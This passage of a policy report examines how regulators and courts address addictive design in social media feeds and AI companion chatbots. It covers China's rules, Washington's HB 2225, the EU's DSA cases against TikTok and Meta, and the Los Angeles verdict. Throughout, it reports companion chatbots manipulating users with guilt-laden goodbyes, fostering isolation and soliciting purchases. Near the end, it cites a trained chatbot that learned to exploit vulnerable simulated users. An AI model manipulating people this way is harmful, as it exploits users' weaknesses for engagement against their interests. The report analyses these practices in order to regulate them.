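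The ban on designing for addiction is close to what many people mean when they ask companies not to optimise for it. But suppose a company always launches the version of its companion app that brings the most return visits, and many users become dependent. The company can say it wanted to build a companion worth coming back to, and its records may cover only return visits. The article on emotional dependency may be easier to enforce, because it seems to depend more on the service's effects on people than on the company's intent.

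The rules also require providers to send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, after major technical changes, and when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must include users' ages and how long they use the service. Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no measure of whether people use the service more than they want to, so an assessment could report heavy use without identifying compulsive use.

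Some of the duties are easier to check. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation, which a tester can check by repeatedly saying goodbye. Fines for serious violations, or for refusing to correct one, are about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. A large company could easily afford that, so the authorities' power to order it to stop providing the service is the stronger threat.

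### Forbidding listed techniques

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, names specific conduct. The House version, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if they know a user is under 18 or aim the chatbot at minors. The bill lists eight techniques, and a conversation transcript is better evidence of some than of others.

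| Technique in the bill | Would a transcript be enough to prove it? |
|---|---|
| "Reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" | Usually |
| "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Not always, because someone must judge what is excessive and what it was designed to do |
| "Mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds" | Usually |
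| "Simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to leave or cut down | Yes |
| Outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or similar dependence | Not always, for the same reason as praise |
| "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults" | Yes |
| "Statements designed to discourage taking breaks" or to suggest returning often | Usually, though the company may dispute the design |
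| Asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | Yes |

Three of the eight use the words "designed to", which brings back some of the difficulty of proving a purpose. A court might infer the design from what the chatbot says. If it tells a teenager that nobody at home understands them, the engineer's intent may not matter.

A list also encourages companies to find techniques that are not on it. The bill's wording on goodbyes covers guilt and loneliness but not hints that the user will miss something by leaving. According to De Freitas, such hints prolong conversations more than guilt does. The ban on discouraging breaks might cover them, and a court could also add them to the list, which isn't exhaustive. But a company's lawyers could argue that the bill doesn't cover them.

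The bill protects adults much less. The chatbot must tell them at the start of a conversation, and every three hours, that it is not human, but the bill's list of techniques does not apply to them. An app could therefore remove its manipulative goodbyes for teenagers and legally keep them for adults, unless another law forbids it, even though the tactic worked on adults in the experiments.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has no such list. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that passage. The enacted law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A companion app could show the reminder on time and still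 display messages urging a teenager to keep chatting. Oregon's SB 1546, which also regulates AI companions, takes effect in January 2027.

### Requiring companies to assess and reduce a risk

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" from their design, including risks to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

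A regulator using this law can start by asking whether a company examined the evidence it had, without having to prove that the company wanted to addict anyone or that a particular user became addicted. The Commission did this in three cases in 2026. Two are described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and the third in the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

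| Case | What the company failed to assess properly, in the Commission's view | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | How much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, among other signs of compulsive use | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective breaks (including at night), a changed recommender |
| Instagram and Facebook, July | Minors' use at night, and how optimising formats such as reels and stories could cause excessive use | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a recommender less focused on engagement |
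| TikTok, November | How the "For You" feed could draw people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image | More reliance on stated preferences, no use of viewing time as a signal, better user controls, regular tests of the algorithm |

In the February and July cases, the Commission drew on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. It objected that both companies' time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that their parental controls required too much effort or skill from parents.

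The Commission's claim that the companies overlooked evidence is easier to support than its claim about the features' effects. A company that leaves its records of children's night-time use out of its risk assessment has not assessed the risk properly, whatever the records show. The demand to switch off infinite scroll rests on the further claim that it causes compulsive use. The press releases cite research indicating that such features may do so, but give no estimate of how many people they affect or how much switching them off would help.

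#### The "For You" feed

The November case examined the ranking itself more closely. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials call it the first time EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may be harmless, but hundreds in a row might do harm, especially to someone with an eating disorder.

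Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. The investigators concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did not work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. According to Society for Computers & Law, the Commission says the button has little effect because viewing time counts for more than what users say they want.

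In records from Kuaishou, users watched videos they flagged as unwanted about as fully as other videos, which supports the Commission's distrust of viewing time. Stated preferences have a different weakness, because someone with an eating disorder may ask for weight-loss videos. To protect that person, the Commission also needs a limit on repetition.

TikTok already had a measure of this kind. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, which describes "dispersion" models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. In the report, TikTok rates a broad group of "online engagement risks" as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, but doesn't say how much repetition the models allow.

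TikTok supported the lower rating by citing the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits. The company could double its removals and a teenager could still receive twenty permitted videos about loneliness in a row. Isola argues that an effective measure should reduce how often, and for how long, people receive harmful sequences. TikTok could have made a testable claim, such as that fewer than 1% of teenage users receive more than five videos about sadness in any fifty.

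#### What has happened since

The companies reject the findings. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. At the end of that month, DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reported that the addictive-design case against Meta was still open and that Meta disputed it. The Commission had announced no final decision in any of the three cases by early December 2026.

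The Commission has proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" is loose enough that a company might comply by giving survey answers 1% of the weight and engagement 99%.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

In the most important US ruling so far, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child.

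Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube contains seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them. Two concern whether YouTube was negligent in designing or running its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five, on warnings, include whether YouTube knew or should have known that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors.

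Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable company would, so jurors did not have to decide whether YouTube wanted to addict anyone. An app can also be a substantial factor in someone's illness even if family, school and other apps contributed. Meta's response, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), was that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may well be true, but it does not rule out one app being a substantial factor.

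The jury also decided that the companies had acted with malice, which Fortune (2026) describes as highly egregious conduct. This finding does not establish purpose, because in California a company can act with malice by consciously disregarding people's safety. According to MLex, the plaintiff's lawyers said that the jury split ten to two. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each.

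Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial in June. The companies had argued that they were protected by Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that Kuhl said the law does not cover the companies' own design choices, and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content it showed. Meta appealed in July and, according to AP (2026), YouTube followed less than a week later. No ruling on either appeal had appeared by early December.

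The verdict concerns one person, so it can't show how many users the platforms harm. It matters mainly for thousands of similar lawsuits, and it may have strengthened the position of states that were suing Meta. In August, during the second week of another trial, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. It denied their allegations, and a judge still had to approve the deal.

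According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta promised that users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. These users will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. These terms are easy to check because they specify features. But the two-hour limit restricts heavy use, so it will stop some teenagers who are happily making videos with friends and miss others who spend 90 minutes a night on the app against their wishes.

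The settlement also addresses the fear that a company will lose users to its rivals if it adopts limits alone. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit on Meta's apps drops to one hour and Meta pays more.

### How outsiders gather evidence

A researcher without the company's cooperation can start with scripted test accounts. In an invented example, forty accounts watch every dieting video to the end and skip everything else, while forty others watch and skip at random. After 500 videos, dieting makes up 35% of the first group's recommendations and 3% of the second's. If the accounts are otherwise identical, the difference in viewing caused the difference in recommendations.

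The same approach works for chatbots, as in the test of how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Such tests show how a product reacts to a particular behaviour, but not how many real people behave that way or how the product affects them. A company that recognises test accounts could also treat them differently. Martin reports that the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them.

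Real users can donate their data to researchers, because EU law lets them obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A year of someone's viewing history could show how often they opened an app at night, including on a phone. A year of chatbot conversations could show whether a user gradually moved from asking for homework help to asking for comfort. But people who donate their data may not be typical users, and in practice the company decides what the file contains. The history also can't show what the user would have seen or done under a different ranking.

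Browser extensions, like those used in the Twitter audit and the later re-ranking experiments, can fill part of that gap. By randomly assigning users to different versions of a feed, researchers can use an extension to establish that a change to the feed caused a change in its users. But extensions usually don't capture phone use, and they can't show why a company chose its ranking.

#### Access that depends on the law

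The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms if they need it to study systemic risks. This could include the results of A/B tests, which are much better evidence of cause and effect than viewing histories. But researchers may struggle to get even basic data. EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* reports the Commission's preliminary finding in October 2025 that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access. The data also covers only outcomes that the company measured or recorded, so it can't include users' reports of losing control if the company never asked for them.

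An auditor can check a company's claims from inside. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. According to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, Meta's settlement would give an independent auditor broad access to company information and let the auditor communicate directly with the states' attorneys general. That auditor could determine whether the midnight block works and whether Meta's published figures match its records.

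An audit is only as strict as the standard it applies. TikTok says in its risk report that it adjusts its tolerance for repeated content as it learns more. An auditor could confirm that TikTok followed its own rule this month without finding out whether the rule protects anyone. A useful audit would need a standard from a regulator, or from a specification that the company can't quietly change.

Internal documents reveal what staff knew and what they compared. At the states' trial against Meta, lawyers confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public promotion of the "Take a Break" feature. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. This is good evidence that the feature could not have protected many teenagers, but it doesn't show that Meta designed it to fail.

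Documents can also point to experiments that outsiders didn't know existed. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show how well the changes worked, but not whether they would have saved him. The case shows why Moehring and colleagues would exempt urgent safety changes from a holdout.

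### Can anyone prove a company's purpose?

Suppose an outsider suspects that a video app keeps autoplay because people can't stop watching. Test accounts can show that the next video starts by itself. An experiment can show that people watch for longer than they intended when it does. Neither can show why the company keeps the feature, because the results would be the same if the company kept it because it thinks users find it convenient.

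Only evidence about the decision can distinguish between these explanations. A memo might read, "Autoplay adds six minutes a day, mostly from people who say they meant to stop. Launch it." This would show that managers knew about the harm and accepted it. A memo recommending autoplay because people lose control would show that the harm was part of the plan. Such a memo is unlikely to exist even in a company with bad intentions, and one employee's message doesn't necessarily represent the company's reasons. Companies that expect lawsuits may also put less in writing.

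When software learns its own behaviour, there may be no harmful purpose to find. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to exploit a small minority of simulated users, although nobody had told it to. An outsider could show that the system earned approval by exploiting people's weaknesses and still find no person who intended it. A law that forbids only a harmful purpose would not hold the company liable. A negligence claim or a duty to assess risks would still apply, because both depend on whether the company should have looked for the problem and acted on it. They therefore suit automated optimisation better, and outsiders have more ways to gather the evidence they require.

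### Vague terms, free speech and small firms

In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the DSA is too vague to support what the Commission is asking of Meta. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what it required. Articles 34 and 35 contain no explicit requirement that autoplay be off by default. The Commission can publish guidelines on specific risks and has issued some on protecting minors, but none on addictive design in general.

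Morgan thinks the findings work better as an opening bid in a negotiation. X's fine, the first under the DSA, came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings against it, and appeals can add years. A company may prefer to offer changes. Meta has since offered some in a different DSA case, promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks, after which the Commission will close that case. This supports Morgan's account, though shortening a reporting form is a much smaller concession for Meta than giving up infinite scroll.

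Defenders of broad wording usually argue that a precise list soon goes out of date, as the gap around teasing goodbyes in Washington's bill suggests. That is a good reason to keep the general duty, but it doesn't resolve Morgan's complaint about penalties. Guidelines would resolve it, because the Commission could name the indicators that every assessment must cover and update them without a new law. Morgan's objection is also weaker against the finding that companies ignored their own data than against the demand for particular features. A platform told to assess risks to children's well-being could reasonably have expected to check how many children were using it at 3 a.m.

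Free speech protection is a more serious obstacle in the United States, where Meta argues that the Los Angeles case tries to get round the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A rule about autoplay or night-time notifications applies whatever the posts contain, so it is easier to defend than a rule about outrage. A law requiring feeds to demote angry political posts would have the government decide which political speech people are less likely to see.

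Rules for chatbots are harder to separate from speech, because a chatbot's manipulation consists of words. Defenders of Washington's approach can reply that it protects children from a commercial product, and that a machine's false claim to feel abandoned adds little to public debate. Courts have not yet settled how much protection a chatbot's output deserves. In China's rules, the article that forbids inducing emotional dependency also bans content that violates "socialist core values", so a regulator can use the same law to protect lonely users and to censor political conversation.

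Small firms can't run every test that a large platform can. The DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply only to the largest platforms, but China requires an assessment before any covered service launches, and Washington's bill has no minimum size. A companion app with 5,000 users couldn't run the eight-week test specified earlier, which needs 21,600 answers in each group, but it could run a thousand scripted goodbyes in an afternoon. Lawmakers could apply bans on specific techniques to every company and require large experiments and yearly audits only from those with millions of users. Exempting small firms altogether would be riskier, because a companion app can seriously harm a few people long before it becomes large.
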